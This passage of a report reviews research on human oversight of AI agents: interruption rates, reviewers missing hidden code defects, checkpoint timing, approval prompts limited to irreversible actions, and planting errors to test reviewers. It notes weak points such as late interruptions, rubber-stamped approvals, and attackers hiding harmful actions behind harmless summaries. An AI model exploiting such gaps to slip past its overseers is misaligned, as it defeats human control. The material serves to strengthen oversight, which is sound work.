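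The two trends are compatible. People who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, so they have little need to interrupt it between prompts. Once they turn the prompts off, they have to watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong. They spend less time waiting, but an interruption can come too late. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) points out that an agent can reach an outside system before an alert goes out, a reviewer decides what to do and a stop command takes effect.

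Anthropic thinks the rise in interruptions indicates some active monitoring. However, many interruptions are not about catching errors. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The study included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February was an exceptionally heavy user.

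The interruption rate also leaves out errors nobody noticed. Suppose a third of interruptions, or 3 per cent of turns, correct a real error. Users would then be catching three-quarters of errors if errors occur in 4 per cent of turns, but only a tenth if they occur in 30 per cent.

Watching an agent closely becomes less practical as it works for longer. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A user who watched a turn that long would lose most of the benefit of delegating the work. The agent can help by stopping when it is unsure. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

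### How well do people check an agent's work?

Controlled studies can measure missed errors because the researchers know where the errors are. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in the last two it had one that the checks didn't reveal. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

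People fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect, so finding it probably took less than five extra minutes. Confidence was a poor indicator of success, since people rated theirs at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect.

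Visible activity was also a poor guide to whether people would catch the defect. They spent 62 per cent of the time not typing when they caught it, compared with 43 per cent when they missed it. Those who caught it may have spent more time reading and thinking. Experienced Python programmers did better than beginners, but experience with AI agents made no difference. A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. In a comparison of just 18 people, they caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

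Better displays can speed up checking without making it more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve people judged answers from a web-browsing agent with this display and with an ordinary record of its steps. When they correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary record. Their overall accuracy was 77 per cent with the new display and 73 per cent with the record, too small a difference to mean much with 12 people. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the record. The agent had wrongly marked some requirements as met, and the green check marks beside them may have reassured people.

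When a user checks an agent's work affects how much of that work an error wastes. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, modelled a user who checks the result so far and, if something is wrong, finds the first error, corrects it and waits for the agent to redo everything from there. In their shopping task, the agent took eight steps of 20 seconds and got each one right 87.5 per cent of the time, so a whole run had only a 34 per cent chance of being correct. If step 2 is wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If the user also checks after step 4, the agent has to redo only three steps, which takes 60 seconds.

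More checks reduce the work that has to be redone after an error, but each check takes time. The model works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time. In an experiment with 48 people, tasks took an average of 229 seconds with these checkpoints, compared with 265 seconds with a single check at the end. The checkpoints saved about 29 per cent of the time when errors came early and 2 per cent when they came in the middle, but made the task 4.5 per cent slower when they came late.

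In the model, a check always reveals whether the work is correct, but Dissanayake's participants often missed hidden defects. The model also counts only time, so a wrong item in a shopping basket counts the same as a deleted database if both take equally long to redo. The best number of checks falls as agents improve. Anthropic's February study reports that Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

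Approving a plan seems to prevent problems more than it helps people catch them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four forms of oversight with 48 people on live websites. The agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based oversight, but people weren't correspondingly better at stopping the ones that still occurred. Whether they intervened depended partly on whether they could tell that a risky moment needed their judgement.

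### Keeping prompts for the actions that matter

One response is to ask less often, and only about actions with serious or permanent effects. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes asking for confirmation before steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the task's normal scope, while low-risk steps are only logged and checked later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists flagging irreversible actions as one alternative to approving every step. It also warns that attackers could wear users down with approval requests or hide a harmful action behind a harmless summary.

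Asking for approval only before irreversible actions could remove nearly all prompts. In Anthropic's February study, an AI model classified only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions through the company's API as apparently irreversible. At that rate, a session with 250 actions would need two prompts. If the user spent a minute on each, they would take two minutes in total, compared with about 21 minutes for 250 prompts of five seconds each.

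But something has to pick out those two actions, and if it misses one, the user never sees a prompt. Harm can also come from many small actions that each look reversible. Prompts would have to be easier to judge as well as rarer, since Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even early in their sessions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing whether the user could undo the action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for banks' AI agents that includes a level of autonomy at which the approver also sees exactly which resource the action will affect.

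In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners also described clicking through familiar prompts when tired or rushed. That is a problem for any system that learns from past approvals, as the delivery robot does.

### Testing the people who approve

An organisation that relies on human approval can find out whether that approval works. Under the proposed banking standard, a claim that people approve an agent's actions fails if the logs show "reflexive acceptance". Logs may reveal approvals that took half a second, but they can't show whether a slower approval was right. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that each team observe whether reviewers get the evidence they need and whether a refusal blocks every route to the action, an audit that its author's own approval queue failed.

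Planting errors is a more direct test. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies place deliberate flaws in their agents' work and measure the share that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss. To measure the speed of oversight as well as its accuracy, it also proposes timing the intervals from an agent's action to an automatic flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a fix. According to the paper, nobody has yet published such a test of the human reviewers who work behind the companies' AI monitors.

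A test that plants errors to see whether reviewers catch them also needs sound work, to show whether they reject too much. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) tested AI reviewers on code changes with planted defects and on 69 changes without them. Depending on the model, the reviewers caught 31 to 46 of the 47 planted defects that reached them and rejected 0 to 40 of the 69 other changes. The models that caught the most defects also rejected the most changes without planted defects, although most of those objections identified real weaknesses.

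Such tests need many planted dangerous requests. A reviewer would have to catch 29 in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they miss fewer than one in ten. If one prompt in 100 is planted, that takes 2,900 prompts, and by then the reviewer's behaviour may have changed. Planting them more often gives a quicker answer, but people who see a dangerous request every few minutes will probably be more alert than in normal work. A company could show each person fewer planted requests by pooling results across a team, though an average could hide one reviewer who approves everything.
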